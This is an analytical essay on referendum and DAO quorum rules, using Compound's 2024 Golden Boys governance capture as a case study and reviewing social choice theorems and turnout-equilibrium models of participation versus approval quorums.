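In May 2024 a pseudonymous trader, Humpy (2024), in *Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault*, asked Compound's treasury to put 92,000 COMP into an investment product belonging to the Golden Boys, a group that Humpy led. Haig, in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*, reports that a security adviser, Michael Lewellen, had traced 325,333 COMP in voting power to the group, 81% of the quorum, much of it only days old. Lewellen's warning brought opponents out to vote, and Humpy withdrew the proposal after 88% of nearly 807,000 votes went against it.

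The Golden Boys tried twice more in July.

| Proposal | Published | COMP requested | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May | 92,000 | about 97,000 | about 710,000 |
| 279 | 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,660 |
| 289 | 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The official record of Proposal 279, Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), lists the quorum as "118.53K of 400K", although nearly 700,000 votes were cast. Votes against evidently don't count toward the quorum. Voting on Proposal 289 ran from Thursday to Sunday, 28 July. The proposal would have moved tokens worth about $24 million, and it passed with 51.8% of the vote, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

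*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) attributes the faction's votes to 29 addresses, which had bought more than 560,000 tokens on exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. With 34 minutes left, the yes side had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly its total in the failed vote a few days before, so anyone watching the count would have expected another defeat. Another 563,591 yes votes then arrived, the last of them eight minutes before the close, bringing the total to 682,191.

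The faction's holdings roughly equaled the whole yes vote, so Y₀ in the capture formula was close to zero. The faction needed at least 400,000 votes to meet the quorum and more than 633,636 to win the majority. Because the majority was the harder condition, the quorum did nothing to stop the capture. It would have mattered only if fewer than 400,000 tokens had voted no.

Pahari and colleagues partly blame apathy for the result. They suggest that voters expected the third proposal to fail like the others, and say that fewer people voted against each successive proposal. The tallies only partly support this, since the no vote fell from about 710,000 to 578,660 and then rose to 633,636. Concealment probably mattered more, because the opponents believed they faced about 325,000 tokens and turned out nearly twice as many. alextnetto.eth and colleagues suspect that Proposal 279 was bait, meant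 to find out how many no votes the other side could muster. The faction cast far fewer votes in that round than Lewellen had already traced to it, which is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't prove it.

An approval quorum above 682,191 votes would have blocked the proposal, but most routine proposals would have failed too, because turnout averaged 508,000 COMP in the first half of 2024 (PGov, Doo_StableLab and AranaDigital, 2024, *Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (GWG)*). About 8% of proposals had already missed the 400,000-vote quorum in the year before September 2024, and the people who manage Compound's lending risks had to put them to a vote again. A participation quorum of, for example, one million votes would have blocked the proposal only if its opponents had not voted, because their ballots brought turnout to 1.3 million.

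The tokens used to vote yes were worth about $33 million, more than the proposal would have moved. But a buyer can resell tokens after the vote, so the cost is the interest plus any fall in the price. The Block reported a fall of nearly 7% in the 24 hours around the result, which would be a little over $2 million on a holding of that size. Montenegro's cost curve instead represents the effort of mobilising people who have one vote each, and the proposed system would use credentials that nobody can sell.

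It is disputed whether this was an attack. Lewellen called it one because the group persisted against the will of all the other delegates. Dennison Bertram, the head of Tally, whose website counts Compound's votes, disagreed. He argued that the group had broken no rule and exploited no flaw in the software, and that the people who should have voted no had not shown up, according to CoinDesk's *'Golden Boys' Move on CompoundDAO Wasn't a Governance Attack* (2024). Humpy maintained that the arrangement did not let anyone steal the money. The trading firm Wintermute replied that only the group could carry out a withdrawal, so Compound could not recall its tokens by itself. Whatever the motive, the result can be called a capture, because about 6.8% of all tokens outvoted 6.3% and the holders of the remaining 87% did not vote.

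### After the vote

Compound's rules delay every approved proposal by two days. Within an hour of the result, an opponent submitted a counter-proposal to transfer control over the execution of proposals to a wallet held jointly by trusted community members. The timing was important because the group could direct the votes attached to the 499,000 COMP, which alextnetto.eth and colleagues calculated would raise its share of all tokens from 6% to 11%. Winning this vote would thus give the group the means to win the next one, a link between rounds that Montenegro's repeated game lacks.

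The two sides had agreed a truce by 30 July, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024), so the counter-proposal was not needed to settle the dispute. Humpy gave up Proposal 289, and the $24 million transfer never took place. In return, Compound's growth team proposed sharing 30% of the reserves that Compound adds each year among holders who lock up their tokens, which would reward large holders, including Humpy.

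Compound responded with extra votes and a veto rather than a higher quorum, which was still 400,000 in a June 2025 vote (Compound, 2025). In September 2024 it delegated 250,000 COMP from the treasury to eight people and organisations that had voted regularly. PGov and colleagues report that average turnout rose to 713,000 and that every later proposal reached the quorum. They run the working group behind the scheme and were asking for its funding to continue, so they had an interest in a favourable account. On the July 2024 figures, those delegates could have raised the number of votes needed for a capture from about 634,000 to 884,000 if all of them had voted no. Some holders object to the method, and *Recall of COMP Delegated via the Delegate Race* calls for the return of the tokens because they dilute the votes of people who bought their own.

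The veto belongs to a "proposal guardian", the community's jointly held wallet, which can cancel a malicious proposal after it has passed. Pahari and colleagues found some support for such a veto in an earlier catalogue of incidents. Of ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote, five failed, and in all five a trusted party could block the proposal. The guardian must also be paying attention, since an attack on another project, Yuan Finance, succeeded even though the project had a guardian.

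Pahari and colleagues also recommend rules against last-minute voting. Lido, another project, accepts only "no" votes on the last day, and three others extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. "Yes" votes for Proposal 289 passed 400,000 in the last 34 minutes, so an extension rule would have given the opponents another two days to find about 48,600 more votes.

Compound's own veto lapsed for more than five weeks in 2025. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) records that the guardian's powers expired on 17 February and that nobody proposed to renew them until 26 March. During that time, a faction with enough tokens would have faced the same defences as Humpy did, plus the additional delegates. Seven months before the next expiry date, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) proposed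 extending the powers to 2030, and voters approved the extension in February 2026.

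## Which threshold rules never reward staying at home?

An opponent considering a boycott has to guess how many other people will vote, and a wrong guess can let the other side win. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules through the properties they satisfy, ask whether a rule can make this guess unnecessary. Under such a rule, a sincere vote is never worse than staying at home, whatever everyone else does.

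Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams named the no-show paradox in 1983. Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) describes it as a voter getting a better outcome by abstaining than by voting sincerely. A rule that never produces the paradox satisfies the *participation criterion*. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) defines this criterion as requiring that, with all other ballots unchanged, every voter finds the result with their ballot at least as good as the result without it.

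The paradox also occurs without quorums. With four or more candidates and enough voters, it can arise under any rule that always elects a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. But it cannot happen in a simple majority vote between two options, because an extra no vote never helps the yes side. When the paradox occurs in a yes–no referendum, the quorum is usually the cause.

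### A quorum of three among five voters

*Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* (Pauly, 2013) gives an example with five eligible voters and a participation quorum of three ballots. Two vote yes, one votes no and two stay at home, so the change passes by 2 to 1. If the no voter had also stayed at home, there would have been only two ballots and the status quo would have survived.

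Pauly objects to such a rule partly because it makes abstentions hard to interpret. A proposed change also fares better under the rule with a 2–1 vote than with a 2–0 vote. Both ways of removing this anomaly turn the rule into an approval quorum.

| Yes–No | At least 3 ballots | At least 2 yes votes | At least 3 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | fails | fails | fails |
| 2–0 | fails | passes | fails |
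| 2–1 | passes | passes | fails |
| 3–0, 3–1, 3–2, 4–0, 4–1, 5–0 | passes | passes | passes |

The rule becomes an approval quorum of two votes if 2–0 also passes, or of three votes if 2–1 also fails.

### Pauly's conditions

Pauly asks whether any other kind of rule never rewards staying at home. In the model, each person votes yes, votes no or abstains, and a blank ballot counts as an abstention. The rule then determines whether yes wins, no wins or the vote is invalid. An invalid vote is distinct from a victory for the status quo, as in Dutch cities, where the council decides after an invalid referendum. Supporters rank a yes first, an invalid vote second and a no last, and opponents rank them in reverse.

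The rule has to meet five conditions:

- *Anonymity*: only the numbers of yes and no votes matter, not who cast them.
- *Neutrality*: if every yes voter switched to no and every no voter to yes, the result would switch too.
- *Weak Pareto optimality*: if everybody votes yes, yes wins.
- *The quorum axiom*: if one side has more votes and the result is still invalid, it stays invalid when some of the voters abstain instead.
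- *Minimal strategy-proofness*: supporters and opponents each have a ballot that is best for them whatever the others do.

The last condition does not require the best ballot to be the sincere one, but the conditions together imply that it is. Suppose abstaining were always best for supporters. If everyone votes yes, yes wins. If the voters then switch to abstaining one at a time, each switch leaves the result at least as good for supporters, so yes must still win when nobody votes. But swapping yes and no ballots does not change an empty ballot box, so by neutrality no would also have to win. A similar argument rules out voting no as the best choice for supporters.

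### Two theorems

Pauly's first theorem states that the only rules meeting all five conditions are *majority quorum rules*. Under these rules, the side with more votes wins if it has at least q votes, and otherwise the vote is invalid. Baden-Württemberg's rule for local referendums has this form, and simple majority rule is the case where q = 1.

A participation quorum can reward staying at home, and in this setting it can tempt supporters of a change as well as opponents. Suppose three of the five voters must take part for the result to be valid, two have voted no and two are staying at home. If the fifth voter supports the change and votes yes, the quorum is met and the change is defeated by two votes to one. If that voter stays at home, the council decides.

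The second theorem covers the usual case, in which a missed quorum preserves the status quo and only two outcomes are possible. Neutrality no longer applies, because the change is harder to pass than the status quo is to keep. Pauly instead requires that a change pass only if yes votes outnumber no votes, and that the sincere ballot be the best one. The quorum axiom now requires that a change that fails despite having a majority also fail when fewer people on either side vote. Only approval quorums, which Pauly calls acceptance quorums, satisfy these conditions together with anonymity and weak Pareto optimality.

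Let q be the smallest number of yes votes with which the change ever passes. Suppose it passes with q yes votes and r no votes. Since passing requires a majority, r is less than q. Adding yes votes or removing no votes cannot stop the change, or else some voter would do better by abstaining. So the change passes whenever there are at least q yes votes and at most r no votes.

The remaining results have at least q yes votes, more than r no votes and a yes majority. If the change failed in one of these, the quorum axiom would make it fail with fewer votes on both sides, including with exactly q yes votes and r no votes. But it passes there, so it must pass in all of them. By the definition of q, it never passes with fewer than q yes votes, so the rule is an approval quorum of q. In the five-voter example, q is 2 and r is 1. The participation quorum is not an approval quorum because the change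 passes with two yes votes and one no vote but fails without the no vote.

The theorem does not determine how high the approval quorum should be. Replacing a 50% participation quorum with a 25% approval quorum would let through every proposal that can pass now. A 50% approval quorum would not let through any proposal that now fails. Any level in between would pass some proposals that now fail and block some that now pass.

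### From one voter to a faction

Pauly's conditions concern one voter at a time, and a boycott usually takes a faction, but the conditions also guarantee that no faction gains by staying at home. Suppose a faction of opponents is staying at home, and its members switch, one at a time, to voting no. Each switch leaves the result unchanged or improves it for the opponents, so the result once they have all voted is at least as good for them as when they all stayed at home. The same argument works for a faction of any size, and for supporters who consider withholding yes votes.

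In the earlier example, 30% of the electorate votes yes and 5% votes no regardless of what the faction does. Under a 50% participation quorum, an opposed faction of 20% gains by staying at home. With an approval quorum of 25%, the change passes whether the faction votes (30–25) or stays at home (30–5). With an approval quorum of 35%, it fails either way. Under an approval quorum, no opposed faction gains by staying at home, whatever its size.

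The second theorem doesn't rule out capture, because the members of a capturing faction vote sincerely. Compound's approval quorum meets the theorem's conditions if each token counts as a voter, yet Proposal 289 passed under it. The theorem also doesn't show that opponents will turn out. If the yes side is sure to miss the threshold, a no vote changes nothing, so an opponent who finds voting a nuisance may stay at home. Equilibrium models take this possibility into account.

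### Rules that the quorum axiom excludes

Anonymity, weak Pareto optimality and strategy-proofness are hard to object to. The quorum axiom is more open to dispute, and without it many other rules qualify. When there are only two outcomes and extra yes votes never hurt the change, the test is whether the number of yes votes needed to pass it ever falls as no votes increase. If it does, some no voter would do better to stay away. Otherwise, the rule never rewards staying at home.

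The table applies the test to five rules. The figures are the shares of the electorate that must vote yes.

| No votes | Participation quorum of 40% | Approval quorum of 20% | 60% of votes cast | Lead of 10 points | No votes capped at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | any | 10% | any |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 20% | more than 10% |
| 20% | more than 20% | more than 20% | 30% | 30% | more than 20% |
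| 30% | more than 30% | more than 30% | 45% | 40% | cannot pass |

Only the participation quorum can reward staying at home. The three rules on the right violate the quorum axiom, because each can reject a proposal that has a majority but pass it if it gets the same number of yes votes and fewer no votes. For example, a 25–20 result falls short of 60% of the votes cast, while 25–10 exceeds it. The cap on no votes resembles the blocking rule that Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested, and Pauly uses a similar rule to show that the quorum axiom does not follow from the other conditions.

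Pauly defends the axiom as capturing what people ordinarily mean by a quorum, and knew of no referendum that used a rule meeting every condition except this one. But qualified majorities are such a rule, and Florida requires 60% of the votes cast to amend its constitution. The second theorem therefore shows that approval quorums are the only *quorums* that never reward staying at home, though other kinds of threshold can share this property. Those thresholds may not serve the purpose of a quorum, since a single yes vote meets the 60% requirement if nobody votes against.

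In 2009 Nicolas Houy characterised participation quorums using a different set of axioms: anonymity, neutrality, weak Pareto optimality, two monotonicity conditions and "minimal decisiveness". As Pauly points out, this gives no reason to adopt such quorums, because the decisiveness axiom has little appeal of its own, and Houy did not claim otherwise. *A new characterization of absolute qualified majority voting* uses an axiom about abstention to identify a stricter family of rules. The axiom says that if someone voting for option y can improve the result for option x by abstaining, then an abstainer cannot improve it by voting for x. Under simple majority rule, both are possible when y leads by one vote. Together with four standard axioms, this one leaves only rules that require a fixed majority of the whole electorate. These rules pass the test above because they are approval quorums of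 more than half.

### Voters who care about validity

The first theorem's guarantee covers people who rank an invalid vote between the two valid results. Someone who cares about direct democracy might instead rank yes first, no second and an invalid vote last. Suppose the majority quorum is three votes and the others have cast one yes and two no. If this person votes yes, the count is 2–2 and the vote is invalid. Voting no gives the no side its third vote and produces a valid result, so this supporter does best by voting against the change.

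Staying at home can also benefit a voter, but only by avoiding a tie. If the others have cast two yes votes and three no votes, another yes vote would create a tie and make the result invalid, while abstaining leaves a valid no. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule with three or more possible outcomes can be strategy-proof for all possible preferences only if one voter decides everything.

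This obstacle disappears when there are only two outcomes, though the earlier example of Portugal's abortion referendums suggests that a missed quorum can have different political effects from a clear defeat. Under an approval quorum, an opponent who would rather see the change lose outright than win a majority but miss the threshold has an extra reason to vote no and no reason to stay at home.

Strategy-proofness alone does not rule out a reward for staying at home. Pauly gives the example of a rule under which a change passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and abstentions combined, and turnout meets a quorum. With five voters and a quorum of four, a 3–0 result fails and a 3–1 result passes. An abstention counts as much against the change as a no vote does, but a no vote can complete the quorum, so opponents have a choice that is always best, which is to abstain. A legislature that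 requires a majority of all members to pass a bill and two-thirds of them to attend would work this way, and walking out could never hurt the minority. This is why the second theorem requires the best ballot to be the sincere one.

### Blank ballots and empty seats

Pauly treats a blank ballot as an absence, which is a reasonable simplification for referendums because few people cast blank ballots. The difference matters more in a parliament, where members can attend without taking sides. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, therefore distinguish between voting yes, voting no, abstaining in the chamber and staying away. They combine four kinds of majority with four kinds of quorum and check whether opponents always have a best choice.

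Only participation quorums can make staying at home better for opponents than voting no. Voting no is at least as good as any other choice for them if the rule sets a minimum for yes votes alone or for yes votes and abstentions combined, or if it caps the number of no votes. Participation quorums are nevertheless the most common kind in the parliaments that Laruelle and Valenciano surveyed, which include those of Belgium and Latvia.

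Adding an approval quorum to a participation quorum does not necessarily stop opponents from gaining by staying at home. Turkey's parliament reportedly required more than a third of its members to be present, more than a quarter to vote yes, and a majority of those present to vote yes. If 30% of the members vote yes and the only others who might attend are opponents making up 5%, the bill passes when the opponents come and fails when they stay away. The approval quorum would prevent this only if it were at least as high as the participation quorum.

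Opponents' options for breaking a quorum also depend on what counts toward it. Until 1890 the US House of Representatives counted only yes and no votes toward its quorum, so members could break it by sitting silently. Speaker Thomas Reed then began to count everyone present, so opponents had to leave the room to break a quorum.

Laruelle and Valenciano also describe a majority rule that none of the parliaments they knew of had ever used. A proposal passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and absences combined, and abstentions count for neither side. In a chamber of 100 members with 30 voting yes, 14 voting no, 41 abstaining and 15 absent, the proposal passes by 30 to 29. More than half the members must attend for anything to pass, since the yes side could not otherwise outnumber the absentees. But opponents cannot exploit this requirement by staying away, because an absence counts the same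 as a no vote. The rule would be severe in a referendum where hardly anyone cast a blank ballot, because it would in effect require yes votes from more than half of the whole electorate.

### What an absence stands for

These thresholds are usually meant to make the result representative of people who did not vote. According to *The voter who wasn't there* (Côrte-Real and Pereira, 2004), no voting rule can ensure this when people can abstain, without an assumption about what abstainers want. Suppose 30% of the electorate vote yes, 20% vote no and 50% stay at home. If the absentees are evenly divided, 55% of the electorate favour the change. If they are all against it, 70% oppose it. The count is the same in both cases, so any result the rule gives will be wrong in one of them.

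Corte-Real and Pereira recommend that designers decide how to interpret abstention and derive the rule from that decision. In an earlier version of their paper (2002), they warn that designers who do not realise they are choosing an interpretation may impose one without a deliberate criterion, and so create problems like the no-show paradox.

A simple derivation assumes that a share p of the absentees favours the change and the rest oppose it. With turnout T, the whole electorate then has a majority for the change if

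Y − N > (1 − 2p)(1 − T).

If p is one half, this is simple majority rule. If p is zero, the yes side needs more than half the electorate. If p is 0.4, the yes side needs a lead of 10 points when half the electorate stays at home, and of 4 points when a fifth does. None of these rules rewards a boycott, because an opponent who abstains instead of voting no raises the required lead by at most one vote while widening the actual lead by one vote.

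No single value of p, the assumed share of absentees who favour the change, produces a participation quorum. In Pauly's five-voter example, the quorum makes the change fail at 2–0, which is right only if at most a sixth of the absentees favour it, and pass at 2–1, which is right only if more than a quarter do.

A defender of participation quorums could answer that absentees may hold different views at different levels of turnout. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) derives quorums and supermajorities by inferring what non-voters prefer. It finds that the lead a proposal needs should depend on turnout and on the time left to vote, so a lead that is enough at high turnout may not be enough at low turnout. If only the final count matters, such a rule gives opponents no reason to stay at home as long as each extra ballot lowers the required lead by at most one vote. A participation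 quorum breaks this limit because no lead is enough just below the threshold, while a lead of one vote is enough once the threshold is reached.

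## What happens in equilibrium when each voter decides alone?

Under an approval quorum, a no vote never hurts the opponent who casts it, but it is worth a trip to the polling station only if it has a good enough chance of changing the result. That chance depends on who else turns out. In the *pivotal-voter model*, which Palfrey and Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, an equilibrium is a pattern of turnout in which everyone's guess about the others is right and nobody wants to change their own choice. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães added quorums to the model in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*. The model has no leaders or parties, so opponents cannot agree on a boycott, and each stays at home only if they have their own reason to.

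### What one ballot can do

*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) compares a participation quorum of four ballots with an approval quorum of three yes votes in a group of nine voters. Each voter prefers one side and knows their own preference, but knows only the probability that any other voter supports the change. Each has a private cost of voting and votes if the expected gain from doing so exceeds that cost. If the quorum is met and the vote is tied, a coin toss decides the outcome.

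Suppose the other eight voters have cast two yes votes and one no vote. The ninth voter's ballot then has these effects:

| Rule | If the ninth voter stays at home | If an opponent votes no | If a supporter votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | passes 2–1 | 2–2, coin toss | passes 3–1 |
| At least 4 ballots | fails, only 3 ballots | 2–2, coin toss | passes 3–1 |
| At least 3 yes votes | fails, only 2 yes votes | fails | passes 3–1 |

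Without a quorum, the opponent's ballot turns a certain defeat into an even chance. Under the participation quorum, it turns a certain victory into an even chance, because it is the fourth ballot and so meets the quorum. Under the approval quorum, it has no effect. A supporter's ballot changes nothing without a quorum but decides the result under either quorum. Both quorums therefore give supporters, but not opponents, an extra reason to vote.

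An opponent doesn't know the count in advance, so they must weigh every possible one. Under the participation quorum, an extra no vote gains the no side half a victory when the other votes are tied at 2–2, 3–3 or 4–4, or when yes leads 3–2 or 4–3. It loses them half a victory when yes leads 2–1 and a whole one when yes leads 3–0, because it completes the quorum. Under the approval quorum, an extra no vote helps at 3–3, 4–4, 3–2 and 4–3 and never hurts.

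A participation quorum of four and an approval quorum of three make the two rules as alike as possible. They give different results for only two of the 55 counts that nine voters can produce. A 3–0 vote passes under the approval quorum but fails under the participation quorum, and a 2–2 vote fails under the approval quorum but goes to a coin toss under the participation quorum. Any large difference in behaviour must therefore come from the incentives, which the experiment built on this case was designed to measure.

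### Three kinds of equilibrium

With any quorum of two or more, nobody voting is an equilibrium. If everyone else stays home, a single ballot cannot meet the threshold, so casting it would take effort without changing the outcome.

There can also be an abstention equilibrium, in which only supporters vote. If all the other opponents stay at home, one opponent's no vote cannot tie or defeat two or more yes votes, so it can never save the status quo. Under a participation quorum it might complete the quorum and help the proposal pass, and under an approval quorum it has no effect, so the opponent stays at home too. A supporter's yes vote then matters only if the other yes votes are exactly one short of the threshold. Supporters vote if that is likely enough to make voting worthwhile.

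In a *coordination equilibrium*, both sides vote with positive probability. Each opponent expects enough other opponents to vote that the result could be close, so their ballot has a good chance of making or breaking a tie and only a small risk of completing the quorum.

Which of these equilibria exist depends on how many people are likely to support the change. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues set the value of winning at 600 points and drew each voter's cost of voting at random between 0 and 100, so voting never costs more than a sixth of the prize. The table shows the percentage of each side that votes. Where both sides vote, opponents are listed first.

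| Chance that each voter supports the change | No quorum | 4 ballots, both sides vote | 4 ballots, only supporters vote | 3 yes votes, both sides vote | 3 yes votes, only supporters vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 9 | 88 and 70 | no such equilibrium | 87 | no such equilibrium | 73 |
| 5 in 9 | 88 and 82 | 87 and 82 | 100 | 85 and 78 | 84 |
| 4 in 9 | 82 and 88 | 82 and 89 | 100 | 77 and 82 | 99 |
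| 3 in 9 | 70 and 88 | 70 and 91 | 100 | 60 and 87 | 100 |

Without a quorum there is a single equilibrium, in which the side that expects to be in the minority turns out at a higher rate. A quorum barely changes this pattern if opponents of the change coordinate on voting. But when two-thirds of voters are likely to support the change, that equilibrium no longer exists under either quorum rule, and all the opponents stay home. Without a quorum, 88% of them would have voted.

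Supporters also face a coordination problem. In the first row, under the participation quorum, their turnout is 87% if they expect one another to vote. If they expect turnout on their own side to be below about 12%, a yes vote has too little chance of completing the quorum, and turnout falls further until nobody votes. Under the approval quorum this tipping point is about 1%, because a supporter needs only two others to vote instead of three. The model does not determine which equilibrium a real group would reach, so it is of limited use for predicting turnout.

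### If voting costs nothing

Maniquet and Morelli assume that voting takes no time, effort or money, so the only reason to stay at home is the fear of doing harm. They also let the size of the electorate vary. The numbers of supporters and opponents able to vote on the day follow Poisson distributions, much as if each member of a huge population had a small independent chance of being available. Every close result therefore has some probability, however small, and a voter can compare one with another. People with no preference abstain.

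Under an approval quorum, a sincere vote can help the voter's side and never hurts it, so everyone with a preference votes sincerely when voting takes no effort. In a large electorate, the share of people who vote for each side is then very close to the share who prefer it, so the change passes when its supporters outnumber its opponents and are numerous enough to meet the quorum.

Under a participation quorum, supporters still always vote, but an opponent's ballot could either erase a one-vote yes majority or complete the quorum and let a yes majority win. An opponent should vote only if the first is more likely. If all other opponents stay home, the first is impossible in any sizeable electorate, so it is always an equilibrium for all opponents to abstain.

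Whether it is the only one depends on the size of the two sides. Let r be the expected share of the electorate that supports the change, s the share that opposes it and q the participation quorum. Suppose all the opponents vote, that r is larger than s, and that expected turnout r + s is above q but r alone is below it. In a large electorate the chance of a tie and the chance of a turnout exactly at the quorum both shrink exponentially as the electorate grows, and the one that shrinks more slowly soon becomes overwhelmingly more likely. Maniquet and Morelli's calculation of the two rates means that opponents will keep voting only if

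2√(rs) > q × (1 + ln((r + s)/q)).

Suppose the quorum is 50%, with 40% in favour and 20% opposed. The left side of the condition is 0.566 and the right side is 0.591, so the condition fails. Turnout is more likely to fall from 60% to 50% than the 40–20 lead is to vanish, so an opponent who considers when their vote could matter will stay at home. If 30% are opposed, the left side is 0.693 and the right side is 0.668, so the condition holds. All the opponents may then vote, or all may stay at home, and both are equilibria.

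The switch comes when the opposition is just under 25%. A boycott by a united faction in the same situation works from 10% up to 40%. When opponents decide separately, those between 10% and about 25% stay at home in every stable equilibrium, so they defeat the change without any agreement. Between 25% and 40%, they may do the same, or they may all vote and lose to the 40% who support the change. The opposition needs something to settle which of these happens, such as a public appeal to abstain, only in this upper part of the range.

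If opponents are unsure about the size of each side, they compare the plausibility of two scenarios. The first is the most plausible one in which turnout exactly meets the quorum and yes has a majority. The second is the most plausible tie with turnout above the quorum. If the first is more plausible, the only equilibrium is for all opponents to abstain. Otherwise there are again two equilibria, one in which all opponents vote and one in which none do.

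### How a change can pass against the majority

The opponents' dilemma leads to two kinds of error. In the familiar one, the status quo survives even though more people want the change than oppose it and enough people care about the question. This happens in the example with 40% in favour and 20% opposed, where a sincere vote would have met the quorum and passed the change by two to one.

In the other error, the change passes although most people with a view oppose it. Suppose the participation quorum is 20%, with 25% of the electorate in favour and 40% opposed. If everyone with a view votes, the change fails by 40 to 25. But suppose each opponent expects the others to stay at home. A single no vote could not defeat a 25% yes vote. It could change the result only if so few supporters voted that turnout was one vote short of the quorum, and then it would make the change pass. So every opponent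 stays at home, and the change passes by 25 to 0.

Maniquet and Morelli think this is implausible when support for the change is far above the quorum, because the opponents could all see that they would gain nothing by staying away. They think it is extremely plausible when support is only slightly above the quorum. With 21% in favour, for example, opponents might well hope that the vote would fail for lack of turnout. The error cannot occur if the quorum is 50% or more, because supporters who could reach it alone would be at least as numerous as the opponents. It is a danger of low participation quorums, such as Azerbaijan's 25%.

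An approval quorum of 20% prevents this second error. If voting takes no effort, the opponents have no reason to stay at home, and the change fails by 40 to 25. But an approval quorum doesn't prevent the first error. If 15% of the electorate are in favour and 6% are opposed, the change fails under either kind of 20% quorum. The 21% who care about it could meet a participation quorum, but the opponents stay at home and turnout is only 15%. Under an approval quorum, there are too few yes votes.

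This comparison is the basis of the theorem in the title of Maniquet and Morelli's paper. Even someone who wants a change to pass only if it has a majority and enough people hold a view should choose an approval quorum over a participation quorum with the same percentage. The approval quorum is strictly better only for quorums below 50%. At 50% or above, it always gives the result that a participation quorum gives when opponents stay at home.

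The theorem uses a demanding standard: a rule fails if any of its equilibria gives the wrong result. With 40% in favour, 30% opposed and a participation quorum of 50%, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes and the change passes, which is the right result by the theorem's own criterion. An approval quorum of 50% has no such equilibrium, because only 40% are in favour. The participation quorum therefore does better here by the weaker standard that some equilibrium should give the right result. The choice between the standards depends on how much one trusts voters to coordinate, and a designer who fears the worst case has good reason to side with Maniquet and Morelli.

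### Voters who are unsure what they want

Quorums are often meant to address the fear that people haven't made up their minds. Maniquet and Morelli therefore add independent voters to the model, who all want the change if the facts favour it and all reject it otherwise. Only some of them know the facts. Committed supporters want the change either way.

Suppose 10% of the electorate are committed supporters, 5% are informed independents and 40% are uninformed independents, with an approval quorum of 20%. If the facts favour the change, the committed and the informed together supply only 15%, so some of the uninformed must also vote yes for it to pass. If too many of them do, the change will pass even when the facts are against it. In equilibrium, each uninformed independent votes yes with a probability of about 20% and otherwise abstains. The expected yes vote is then 23% if the facts favour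 the change and 18% if they don't, so the change passes only in the first case.

Under a participation quorum, this fails because of how informed voters behave. Suppose the quorum is 20%, committed supporters are 22%, informed independents 5% and uninformed independents 40%. When the facts are against the change, the informed stay at home for fear of completing the quorum. The uninformed also abstain, because if a no vote from them changed the result, it would most likely do so by completing the quorum. The change passes on the votes of the committed supporters alone, though twice as many people would have rejected it.

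### How strong is the reason to stay at home?

These results are for large electorates, where they depend on very small probabilities. Suppose the expected electorate is 1,000, of whom 400 support the change, the participation quorum is 500, and all other opponents stay home. One opponent's ballot can then help the change pass only if exactly 499 people vote yes. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of this is about one in five million, and it falls exponentially as the electorate grows.

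If opponents consider nothing else, even so small a risk is enough to keep them at home. In practice, the slightest sense of duty to vote, or enjoyment of voting, would outweigh it. An opponent who finds voting slightly annoying would stay at home under either kind of quorum. The individual incentive to stay at home is serious in a committee or a shareholders' meeting, where one ballot often decides whether there is a quorum. In a national referendum, it can't explain why millions of opponents stay at home, unless they greatly overestimate the importance of their own ballots or someone organises them.

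### If voting costs something

In *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (2023; published in the *European Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko assume that every voter has the same positive cost of voting, c. Let N be the number of voters, Q the quorum in votes and α the probability that any one voter backs the status quo. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so c = 0.13 means that voting costs 13% of the value of winning. As in the nine-voter case, nobody is indifferent.

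Their first result is that abstention equilibria are identical under a participation quorum and an approval quorum with the same Q. If no opponent votes, the number of ballots equals the number of yes votes, so the two thresholds are the same. Each supporter compares c with the chance that exactly Q − 1 of the others vote yes. If x is the probability that any given voter turns out and votes yes, that chance for ten voters and a quorum of three is

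36x²(1 − x)⁷.

It reaches its maximum of about 0.31 when x is 2/9. If voting costs more than 31% of the prize, nobody votes under either rule.

Under an approval quorum, opponents in this model stay home because they have no reason to vote, whereas Maniquet and Morelli's opponents turn out because voting is free. This difference in voting costs is the main source of disagreement between the two studies. An opponent who can vote for free does so whenever the expected gain is above zero, but one who faces a cost votes only if the gain exceeds it. A lone no vote against several yes votes has no chance of saving the status quo, so it isn't worth the cost.

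Maniquet and Morelli do discuss costs, and conclude that they "do not change the picture". They allow costs to differ between people, and to be zero or negative for those who like to vote. They correctly point out that an approval quorum still doesn't reward anyone for staying at home, but Vorobyev and colleagues show that opponents can stay at home without a reward. If voting is a nuisance for all of them and each expects the others to stay away, they abstain just as completely under an approval quorum. The number of people who vote for the sake of voting therefore matters for the choice between quorums. Dutiful opponents would turn out under an approval quorum whatever the others did, and each of them would make a close result more likely, which would make other opponents more likely to vote no.

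### Where the two quorums differ

The two rules can give different results only in a coordination equilibrium, and even there Vorobyev and colleagues find that the differences in turnout, results and welfare are small. More importantly, a coordination equilibrium exists in fewer cases under an approval quorum.

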